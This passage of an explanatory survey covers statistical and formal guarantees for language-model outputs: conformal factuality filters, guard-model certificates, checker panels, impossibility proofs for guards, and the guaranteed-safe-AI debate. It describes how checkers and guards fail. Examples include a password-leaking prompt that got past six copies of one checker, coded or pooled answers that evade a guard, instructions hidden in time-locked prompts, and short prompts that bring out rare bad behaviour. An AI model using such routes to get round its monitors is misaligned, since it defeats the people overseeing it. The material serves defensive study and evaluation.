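| Claim | Other answers that support it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves pain and swelling | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Adults can take 400 mg at a time | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| Take it with food | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| You can take 3,200 mg a day without a prescription | 2 of 5 | No |
| Do not take it if you have had a stomach ulcer | 1 of 5 | Yes |

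With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 2, the filter keeps the first three claims. It deletes the daily limit, which is false because the usual limit without a prescription is 1,200 mg. It also deletes the true ulcer warning because only one of the other answers mentioned it.

The guarantee holds only on average and assumes exchangeability, so an attacker or a change of users can void it. It also assumes that the language model that joins the remaining claims in the last step neither adds nor alters any.

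### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labelled every claim themselves. For short biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were entirely correct. The filter raised the share of entirely correct answers to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and deleted a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by deleting about a tenth of the claims.

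These results come from testing each answer with a threshold set using the other 49. In a separate check, with half of the 50 answers used for calibration and the other half for testing, the share of correct answers varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A deployer who labels 25 answers and aims for 80% correct could therefore easily get closer to 70%.

Mohri and Hashimoto also warn that the share of correct answers for one subject or group of users may differ greatly from the target. Bay Area Science's talk announcement *Statistical methods for assessing the factual accuracy of large language models* describes newer conformal methods that address this dependence on topic. Calibrating each topic separately also works, but a 95% target then requires at least 19 labelled answers per topic. With only 19, the threshold is the highest score of any false claim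 in them, so one high-scoring false claim can leave most answers on that topic with no claims.

### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting claims one at a time can break an argument. If an answer says "your kidneys are working poorly, so take half the dose" and the filter deletes the first part, the patient receives an instruction without its reason. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes coherent factuality, a stricter standard by Rubin-Toles and colleagues. Their software uses a language model to draw a graph of which claims follow from which, because nobody has the true graph. The software then keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it.

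Mo and colleagues check each step as the model writes it and try another continuation when a step fails. They report that 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid, but on a set of physics problems only 50.1% of the answers were right. The two figures are compatible because the paper's definition of validity doesn't require an answer to address the question.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, keep the longest opening stretch of an argument in which every step looks reliable. One of their examples shows why order matters. James has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model leaves out the loss and computes a new total of 104 instead of 96. That step has a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156. The later steps all score below 0.05, because each follows correctly from the wrong total. A filter that judged each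 step separately with the same threshold would delete the wrong total but keep the wrong final answer. Cheung and colleagues' method cuts the argument off at the mistake, and a second model call then finishes it correctly.

They choose the threshold by conformal risk control, which extends split conformal prediction to other kinds of failure. The deployer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. Here it is 1 if the kept steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. The software then picks the loosest threshold for which

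(1 + total loss over n calibration cases) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The extra 1 allows for the new case itself failing. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, at most four of them may fail.

The standard proof requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss. This condition holds here because an error that enters the kept stretch of text stays in it as the threshold loosens. It would fail if the loss were the share of false claims in an answer, since that share falls when the filter lets another true claim through. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove a version that requires the condition to hold only on average.

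At a 5% risk target, Cheung and colleagues' method kept 97.2% of the steps in arithmetic problems and 81.6% in school word problems. Accepting or rejecting each argument as a whole kept slightly fewer, 95.8% and 77.9%.

### Emptied answers and missing warnings

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so conformal factuality counts it as correct. The guarantee therefore covers a mixture:

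share of answers with no false claim = share emptied + share with text left × share of those that are fully correct

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured each part separately. Their system searches Wikipedia up to three times before it answers, and a claim scores highly if it resembles a passage that matched the search well. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, half of them for calibration. The table shows what the filter left at a 95% target.

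| Model and questions | Answers with any text left | Claims left | Share of non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

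For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the formula gives 82.8% + 17.2% × 89.1% = 98.1%, which is above the 95% target. But a user reads only the answers that have text, and 11% of those contained an unsupported claim, more than twice the 5% a user would expect from the target.

The filter also deleted a lot of supported text. Before filtering, 65.3% of these answers were fully supported. Only 17.2% of all answers had any text left afterwards, so the filter completely deleted a fully supported answer for at least 48% of questions.

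Part of the loss comes from the small calibration set, because with 30 cases and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest score that any unsupported claim received. The score itself is a more basic problem, because a false sentence about ibuprofen can resemble a passage about ibuprofen as closely as a true one does. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports similar losses with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. At a 95% target, 10–51% of answers kept any text and 4–31% of claims remained. At a 90% target, 32–78% of answers kept any text and 20–60% of claims remained.

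Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose measuring whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They found that strict targets often leave too little correct information, and that the guarantee fails when the questions change or distractors are present. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Better scoring can keep more true claims, but filtering can't add facts missing from the original answer.

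Missing warnings are the more serious danger in medicine. The filtered ibuprofen answer counts as a success because everything in it is true, yet it could lead someone with a history of ulcers to take the drug. Scoring by agreement makes this error likely, because a warning that applies to few patients may appear in few of the sampled answers and so score as low as a doubtful claim. Keeping only the beginning of an answer also removes warnings when the model puts them last.

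Neither guarantee limits these omissions, because both apply only to false statements. A deployer can have the filter keep or delete a dose and its warnings together. For a short list of drugs, ordinary code can also add each drug's fixed warnings, after filtering, to any answer that names it. Someone has to write those warnings in advance, which is practical for Utah's 192 drugs but not for every medical question.

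### When no sampled answer is right

Another way to use conformal prediction is to sample several complete answers and show the user a set that probably includes a right one. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024) calibrate one rule for when to stop sampling and another for which answers to reject. This works like the robot's set of options, except that a list of options can always contain the right choice by including "none of these", while samples of free text may all be wrong.

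If none of the sampled answers is right for 15% of questions, even showing the user every sample would include a right answer for only 85%, so a looser threshold can't raise coverage above that. Drawing more samples lowers the 15%, and in principle a model that gives every string a positive probability would eventually write the right answer. But that might take billions of attempts, and the user would have to find the answer among them.

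Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, measure this limit before they promise anything. They sample 20 answers to each calibration question and count the questions for which all 20 are wrong. This count, divided by n + 1, is the minimum risk level. If 150 of 1,000 calibration questions have no right sample, the minimum is 150/1,001, or 15.0%. Above it, they set the threshold by conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 whenever the set has no right answer. (Because of the extra 1 in that formula, the lowest target the rule can actually meet is 151/1,001.)

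They tested five open-weight models on six datasets, including two of medical exam questions. Coverage usually missed targets stricter than the minimum and met looser ones. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, but by less and less. With this approach, a deployer can at least learn when a target is out of reach, but the definition of a right answer is weak. A small model scores how similar a sampled answer is to the reference answer, and a score of 0.7 out of 1 counts as right, so "take 500 mg" could well pass when the reference answer is "take 50 mg".

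*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) limits its coverage guarantee to matchable questions, those for which at least one sampled answer matches the reference. By calibrating only on these questions, Azizi can guarantee, say, 90% coverage among new matchable questions, regardless of how many questions are unmatchable.

In use, nobody knows which questions are matchable, because that requires the reference answer. Azizi therefore trains a classifier to predict it from the question alone. Let ρ be the share of questions in the predicted group that turn out to have no match. Coverage in that group is then

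at least 1 − α − ρ and at most 1 − ρ.

With α = 10% and ρ = 15%, coverage is between 75% and 85%, so a wrong prediction of matchability directly reduces coverage. In tests with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, coverage averaged 74% in the predicted group and 65% overall. The classifier found easier questions, but even if a deployer sent all the others to a person, about a quarter of the remaining sets would contain no right answer.

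A set of answers that contains the right one is still hard to use, because a patient who sees three different doses doesn't know which to take. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead have the model give one answer or say that it doesn't know, and aim to bound the share of given answers that are right. To see how the bound is calculated, suppose the model would be right on 60% of questions, and the system answers half of all questions, including three-quarters of those the model would get right. Then 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 90% of the given answers are right.

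This is the figure a user cares about, but the bound treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, so a small set needs an extra margin. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the given answers were right, which is still far too low for medical advice.

### C-SafeGen checks an answer as the model writes it

So far, the methods in this section have concerned truth. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply similar statistics to harmful content, and act before the answer is finished. They use a guard model, a language model trained to classify text into categories such as violence, group hate and "safe". The system works as follows:

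1. The language model writes until it is likely to end a sentence or line.
2. The guard model reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives each category a probability.
3. If "safe" does not lead the other categories by a set margin, the software deletes the latest claim and the language model writes a new one.
4. If the model gets stuck, the software adds random noise to its internal state so that it writes something different.

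Without the fourth step, this procedure doesn't in general produce the same distribution as discarding whole answers until the guard accepts one, although Kang and colleagues state a theorem that it does. The software rewrites only the latest claim, so, like masking, it can keep an opening even when the guard rejects most of the ways to continue it. The difference affects which answers users see, but not the certificate.

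The certificate limits the average risk score, where an output's risk score is 1 minus the probability that the guard gives to "safe". Kang and colleagues run the system on a set of calibration prompts, average the scores and calculate an upper limit on the true average at a chosen confidence level, using the smaller of two standard statistical limits. For example, if the average is 5% over 500 outputs, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 7.5%.

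The theorem's wording implies that the limit applies to each output's score, but the proof limits only the average. If 5% of outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, an upper limit of 7.5% on the average is correct, even though one output in 20 has the worst possible score. A second theorem covers the reverse case, in which the deployer chooses a tolerable average and the software tests several settings and keeps those that meet it. The test is stricter when there are more settings to compare.

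The tests used two Llama models and two public sets of harmful requests, with added text optimised to defeat the models' training. The measured average stayed below the certified limit throughout and was lower for C-SafeGen than for the alternatives. With a target of 10%, all the settings tested stayed below it. An answer took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the software stored intermediate results, compared with more than 40 for writing ten answers and picking the safest. The limit is valid for the attacks in the calibration prompts, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks may break it.

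### When the judge is also a model

C-SafeGen certifies a limit on the guard model's average score, so the guard takes the place of a written specification. If the guard answered only yes or no, the average score would be the share of outputs it flags. Suppose the certificate allows 5% of outputs to be flagged, and another 5% are harmful but unflagged. Up to 10% of outputs could then be harmful without violating the certificate.

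Using the same guard to filter and grade answers makes this gap harder to notice. Suppose a model without a filter gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the guard detects three-quarters of them. The system rewrites the detected answers until they pass the guard. Of the answers that reach users, 5 in 85, or 5.9%, are harmful, but the guard scores nearly all of them as safe because the filter has already removed the failures that the guard can detect.

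A general-purpose guard may also look for the wrong things. One that screens for violence and hate, for example, can miss a wrong dose of ibuprofen. A narrow deployment needs a judge that applies the deployment's own rule, such as "never tell a patient to stop a prescribed drug", and people have to check how often that judge is wrong. If they read 300 randomly chosen outputs that the judge accepted and find no harm, the rate of missed harm is at most 1% by the zero-failure formula. Adding the certified limit of 5% for flagged outputs gives a total harm rate of at most 6%. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence by the union bound.

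The factuality results also depend on who or what judges the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims by hand because they had found many errors in labels from paid crowd workers. In Rehman and Yeh's tests, models from the same family wrote the answers and judged whether the evidence supported them. A model that misreads a passage when writing may misread it again when judging, which would make the reported 89–96% too high.

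### Several checkers that miss the same thing

If one judge is unreliable, a natural response is to use several. As with Utah's AI, doctor and pharmacist, the judges' error rates can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a panel of checkers on an early customer service bot based on GPT-3.5. The bot had access to an employee password and was instructed not to reveal any part of it. They used a prompt that often tricked the bot into revealing some of it. In a first sample of 50 replies, 11 revealed at least part of the password.

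Six calls to GPT-3.5 then checked each reply. If at least four disapproved, the bot wrote another. In the first sample, a single checker had approved 18.4% of the bad replies. If every bad reply had that same chance with every checker, the probability that at least three of six would approve one is

1 − (0.816⁶ + 6 × 0.184 × 0.816⁵ + 15 × 0.184² × 0.816⁴) = 8.0%.

On this assumption, Watts and Sokol predicted that 2.2% of approved replies would be bad. The actual figure was 32 in 1,000, or 3.2%. A second prediction, which allowed for some bad replies being harder to catch than others, was 4.2%.

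The checkers did worse than the comparison with 2.2% suggests. They rejected 137 replies, one of them wrongly, and passed 32 bad ones, so they missed 19% of the 168 bad replies. That is more than twice the predicted 8.0% and about the same as the rate for a single checker. The final failure rate stayed fairly close to the prediction because the bot happened to write fewer bad replies than in the first sample.

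Copies of one model miss the same things. If a reply hints at the password in a way GPT-3.5 doesn't detect, six copies will probably all approve it.

Watts and Sokol nevertheless extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion. They estimate that this would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked reply with their first method and about 160 times as much with their second. Both estimates come from 11 bad replies. By the zero-failure formula, a kind of reply that fools every checker could make up as much as 24% of bad replies and still be absent from a sample of 11. Adding checkers would raise the cost without catching replies of that kind. A deployer should therefore measure the share of known bad replies that get past all the checkers together, as was done for the 19% figure, instead of multiplying the checkers' separate error rates.

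Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding a seventh copy of the model. Ordinary code that searches each reply for the exact password catches every word-for-word leak, including any that all six models miss, but it doesn't catch a reply that reveals only the first letter.

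## Systems that can write anything: what the impossibility proofs rule out

Code that searches replies for an exact password can be both sound and permissive, because its rule depends only on which characters appear. Rules about what a text does or means are harder to enforce. For systems that write free text, researchers have proved that some rules have no perfect guard and that some guards would need too much computing time. They have also proved that prompts can bring out unlikely behaviour and that good predictors of text make factual errors. All these proofs rest on assumptions that many narrow deployments do not meet.

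### A rule that no guard can enforce perfectly

Suppose a programming assistant can output any string of any length, and its rule is "never output a program that deletes files when run". Amer and colleagues prove that such a system can have a guard that is both sound and permissive if and only if the rule is decidable. The same condition applies to a monitor of actions.

If an algorithm can decide the rule, the guard can run it on each output. The converse takes more care, because a guard may look at the prompt as well as the output, and it only has to be right about outputs that the system can give to that prompt. With a perfect guard, the following procedure decides whether the rule forbids a string w:

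1. Try every combination of a prompt and a sequence of random choices, one after another, until one makes the system output w.
2. Show the guard that prompt and w.
3. Answer "forbidden" if the guard blocks w and "permitted" if it passes w.

The search always ends because the system can output any string, and the answer is always right because the guard makes no mistakes.

The remaining step, showing that no algorithm can decide the file rule, uses Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program D that reads a program's text and uses the algorithm to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts,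 so the algorithm cannot be right about every program.

Now take any program M and write a new program around it:

1. Simulate M in memory, without touching any files.
2. If the simulation ends, delete a file.

The new program deletes a file exactly when M stops. So an algorithm that decided the file rule would also decide whether M stops, for every program M, which Turing proved impossible. The file rule is therefore undecidable and has no perfect guard. The same reasoning applies to every rule that judges programs only by what they do, as long as it forbids some programs and permits others.

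Every guard for this rule is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible. Every sound guard therefore blocks infinitely many harmless programs.

Adding randomness does not help, because a guard that makes random choices still has at least an even chance of being wrong about some output. Retraining the assistant to write only harmless programs does not help either, because it would then be unable to write infinitely many of the harmless ones. If it could write them all, anyone could classify a program by running it while listing everything the assistant can write. Eventually, the program would either delete a file or appear on the list.

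Some rules about meaning are undecidable too. No algorithm can pick out every false statement of arithmetic, but one can if the statements involve only addition. A rule against messages that lead the reader to do harm is undecidable if the reader carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues stress that this result is not about persuading people.

### What the guard theorem leaves open

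A sound guard is easy to build if it is allowed to block harmless programs. It could pass only programs written in a language that has no delete command. Or it could consider only programs for which it can calculate a maximum number of steps from the text, and run each one in a sandbox before passing it. Changing the rule also helps. The rule "never output a program that deletes a file in its first million steps" is decidable, because the guard can run the program for a million steps and watch for deletions.

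Real systems have a length limit, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A table with a verdict for every possible output within the limit would be a perfect guard. However, no single algorithm can produce the right table for every limit, because it would then decide the original rule. The guard for a particular limit may need little compute, be impossibly large, or be unknown. Some programs delete a file only if a search succeeds, so the table would have to contain the answer to every mathematical conjecture that a program within the limit can test.

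The theorem is about the number of strings and does not limit how often a guard is wrong in practice. Suppose 5,000 different answers make up 99% of what a parcel chatbot writes. Staff could classify all 5,000, and the guard could pass the permitted ones and block everything else. That guard is sound, and it would wrongly block at most 1% of the chatbot's answers. Amer and colleagues prove that such a guard exists for any rule, any distribution of outputs and any tolerance above zero. For a chatbot that rarely writes the same paragraph twice, though, the list would be far too long for anyone to classify.

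Similar proofs have been used to support much broader conclusions. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that a similar argument would make every program unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Engineers have also proved properties of much larger programs, including the core of an operating system. They wrote those programs so that they could analyse them, whereas a guard has to deal with whatever the model writes.

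### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

A length limit does not help if the rule restricts what the reader learns. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model can write its answer in any reversible code the user asks for, and that the guard does not have the code. Any harmless-looking text could then be a coded version of a forbidden one, so a guard that checks only the output has to block everything or nothing. This does not contradict the table of verdicts, which enforces a rule about fixed strings, whoever reads them. The proof does not cover a guard that also has access to the user's request.

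A rule about fixed strings can work well in practice. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter that compared each reply with a list of known secrets let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. By the zero-failure formula, this result supports an upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate for attacks of that kind.

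Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can collect permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something the guard would have blocked. In principle, this works even if the guard permits only two different answers, because each choice between them can convey one bit, and enough bits can encode any text.

A small output space limits how fast this can happen. If there are m possible answers, each one carries at most log₂ m bits.

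| Output | Possible answers | Most information per answer | Most in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-option menu | 3 | 1.58 bits | 198 bytes |
| Utah renewal, one prescription | 4 | 2 bits | 250 bytes |
| Utah renewal, whole drug list | 577 | 9.2 bits | 1,147 bytes |
| Free text, 100 tokens | about 10⁴⁷⁰ | 1,561 bits | 195,000 bytes |

A thousand answers from the three-option menu can therefore convey about 198 characters of plain text. With ideal compression they might convey about 1,500 characters, since English carries roughly one bit of information per character. One paragraph of free text has about the same capacity as 985 menu answers.

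These ceilings cover only the information conveyed by the choice of answer. An error message adds another option, and response time can also convey information. A deployer can lower the total by limiting requests. If each user gets ten answers a day, the three-option menu conveys at most 16 bits a day to each user, or two characters, although several users could pool their answers.

How much a system leaks depends on what it knows and what it can be told to do. A renewal system that sees only the requesting patient's records has few secrets to reveal to that patient. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their worst case requires a guard that lets the request through and a model that encodes text reliably, which they thought GPT-4 would struggle to do. Someone combining ordinary answers also has to know how the parts fit together.

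For free text, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose limiting leakage directly. They measure how much an answer is expected to raise an attacker's confidence in forbidden knowledge. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for dependence between the answers that is zero in simple cases. To meet the limit, the system withholds answers at random and gives each one with probability

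t = ε / the most that any single answer could leak.

Suppose the deployer tolerates 1 bit of leakage in total across 100 answers, and one answer could leak up to 1 bit. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 1%, so the system withholds 99 in 100 answers, including those to honest users. Using the formula also requires the worst case over every possible question and everything an attacker might already know, which is hard to calculate for a real model.

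Random withholding is crude, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method meeting the limit restricts what honest users can learn. The restriction is mild when the honest question has little to do with the forbidden one. Users of a parcel chatbot lose almost nothing when it withholds information about weapons. Users of a medical chatbot lose more, because the facts that help one person avoid an overdose could help another cause one.

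### Filters with limited computing time

A perfect guard may exist and still be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for certain models using time-lock puzzles. These are locked messages that anyone can create quickly but nobody can open without a long chain of calculations, even with many computers working in parallel. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

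If they do, there are models that follow harmful instructions hidden in ordinary-looking prompts, and any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish those prompts from innocent ones. A related theorem covers outputs. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the output theorem in a wider framework and replaces the numerical harm score with a yes-or-no verdict.

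The theorems show that such models are possible, but not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a good reason to be cautious about a model from an untrusted supplier. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because the output theorem's measure of harm was also constructed for the proof.

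Many narrow deployments do not meet the proofs' assumptions. The prompt theorem assumes a large variety of innocent prompts in which to hide a harmful one. If patients answer eight yes-or-no questions instead of typing, there are only 256 possible inputs, and developers can test them all. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as with a drug not on Utah's list. Their theorems concern filters outside the model, so the theorems do not rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings.

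### Prompts that bring out unlikely behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a fairly short prompt can bring back bad behaviour that training has made very rare.

The impossibility proofs treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, which starts with a small weight α. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which part is producing the text. A sentence that fits the bad part better typically multiplies that part's odds by e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. If α is one in a billion and β is 10, each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The bad part's odds are then about 1 to 2 after two sentences and more than 10,000 to 1 after three.

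To bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to 1, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of this length exists:

number of sentences = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

With ε at 0.1, the example needs 2.4 sentences, so three are enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer raises the figure only to 3.1. Choosing the best of n answers adds ln(n)/β sentences, which is less than half a sentence for 100 answers.

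Wolf and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they trained a second model to stand in for it. They tested two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. They predicted that the behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it changed at roughly that point. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

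The theorem applies only if part of the model behaves badly on average after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest. People often leave out this condition when they summarise the theorem as "any behaviour with nonzero probability can be prompted out". A string that the model would write once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts need not belong to any such part. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines the more general question of whether every possible output of a network has an input that produces it. A network built by stacking layers with this property also has it, but the property can fail for particular weights. The outputs considered are lists of real numbers, so proving the property for a network would not establish that someone could type a prompt for every text.

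The theorem also applies to the model alone, without safeguards such as constrained decoding or VALID. No prompt can make a system with constrained decoding output a string that the format excludes, or raise the probability of a single text above VALID's limit. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but a limit of two or three sentences would rule out most free-text uses.

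### Factual errors in models that predict well

Developers first train a language model to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model which does this well will state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contains no errors.

New text will contain many true statements that were not in the training data, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor therefore has to reserve some probability for unseen statements of this kind. But it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

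The amount to reserve is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, by an estimate that dates from 1953. With at least 99% probability over training sets of n documents,

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

Miscalibration measures how far the probabilities a model assigns to statements are from the frequencies of those statements in real text. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, a fifth of the facts appear just once in a set of a million documents, and there are a million false statements for every true one. The error rate is then at least 20% − 0% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 19.3%.

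Kalai and Vempala say that this does not make such errors inevitable. Developers can train the model further so that it avoids doubtful statements, though this makes its calibration worse. The bound does not apply to facts that follow from rules, such as sums, or to facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the usual dose of ibuprofen. It can apply to facts that may appear only once, such as a drug interaction from a single case report. There is also no clear statistical reason for errors when software can check the answer against a source, such as a company's leave policy.

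*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the result to all kinds of errors in responses to prompts, including responses from models that search for information. *Innovation* (2026) derives new lower bounds and notes that, without one of Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumptions, the original bound becomes useless once the training set is large enough.

A separate line of work uses computability theory to argue that every model must make errors on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this for infinite sets of inputs, but proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of an error as small as desired. It does not show that anyone could collect that data, so the error rate measured on the actual task is still the useful figure for a deployer.

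### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about how an AI system affects the world, not just about its text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must not happen there. A verifier then proves, according to the world model, either that the system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it fails. CaMeLoT's check of an agent's program is a small example, in which the world consists of a few tools.

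Yoshua Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the probability of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their system considers many theories of how the world works and adjusts the weight of each as data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value, over all theories, of (current weight × predicted harm) / (δ × initial weight of the true theory)

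The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ. As long as it has not, the true theory's weight times its predicted harm is at most the largest such product on the list. Dividing that largest product by the true theory's weight gives the limit on its predicted harm.

Suppose δ is 5%, the true theory started with a weight of 1%, and the most alarming theory now has a weight of 1 in 10,000 and predicts a 10% chance of harm. If no other theory has a larger product of weight and predicted chance of harm, the limit is 0.00001 / 0.0005 = 2%. If the true theory had started with a weight of one in a million, the limit would be 200, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the deployer has to guess its initial weight, and the limit fails if the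 list leaves out the true theory.

Critics attack this link between the model and reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified picture of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the software's internal design but not the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal has just moved the problem "around a bit", because someone still has to establish that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

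Ball and colleagues make a different objection to a later proposal by Bengio and colleagues, in which a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals would screen other systems' plans. The output theorem implies that even a more powerful screener may miss some dangerous plans. Bengio and colleagues accept that the screener must be as intelligent as the system it checks, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

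*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers the main criticisms of it. A world model does not have to be exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, can be true and sufficient for a proof of safety. Guarantees can be probabilistic and can cover short periods, with a monitor that switches to a simpler backup system when events diverge from predictions. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, but this one makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. Testing cannot replace it, because nobody can test every input and every future environment.

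The reply is convincing for quantities that the modellers know about. In the Utah pilot, a cautious world model could allow for any level of kidney function. The verifier would then not approve a drug that is dangerous in kidney disease until the patient supplied a recent test, which makes the service less useful but keeps the guarantee. But if nobody has included kidney function in the model, the proof can still succeed, and a monitor that does not measure kidney function will not detect the harm. The specification likewise covers only the harms that someone has written down. Experts have a realistic chance of finding the important factors for a short list of drugs, but the critics have the stronger case for a general assistant that advises millions of people on anything.

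Research since then has concentrated on the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority but describes such models as still challenging to construct. It also suggests turning part of what an AI has learned into verified code. This suits steering a rocket better than recognising one's mother, because nobody can write down precise rules for recognising her. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a simpler, checkable version alongside it, with a measured error between the two. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, warns that accurate predictions are not enough for safety, since errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

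The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025, ARIA dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme now puts more effort into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* lists software verification, hardware security and the control of physical systems among possible applications.

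In a later update, ARIA moved the main focus of its applications work from physical systems to cybersecurity. Models of software can be much more exact than models of a hospital or a power station, because the code determines most of what happens. Critics such as Dickson already accept that verification can work for software, so success there would not settle the dispute about the physical world.
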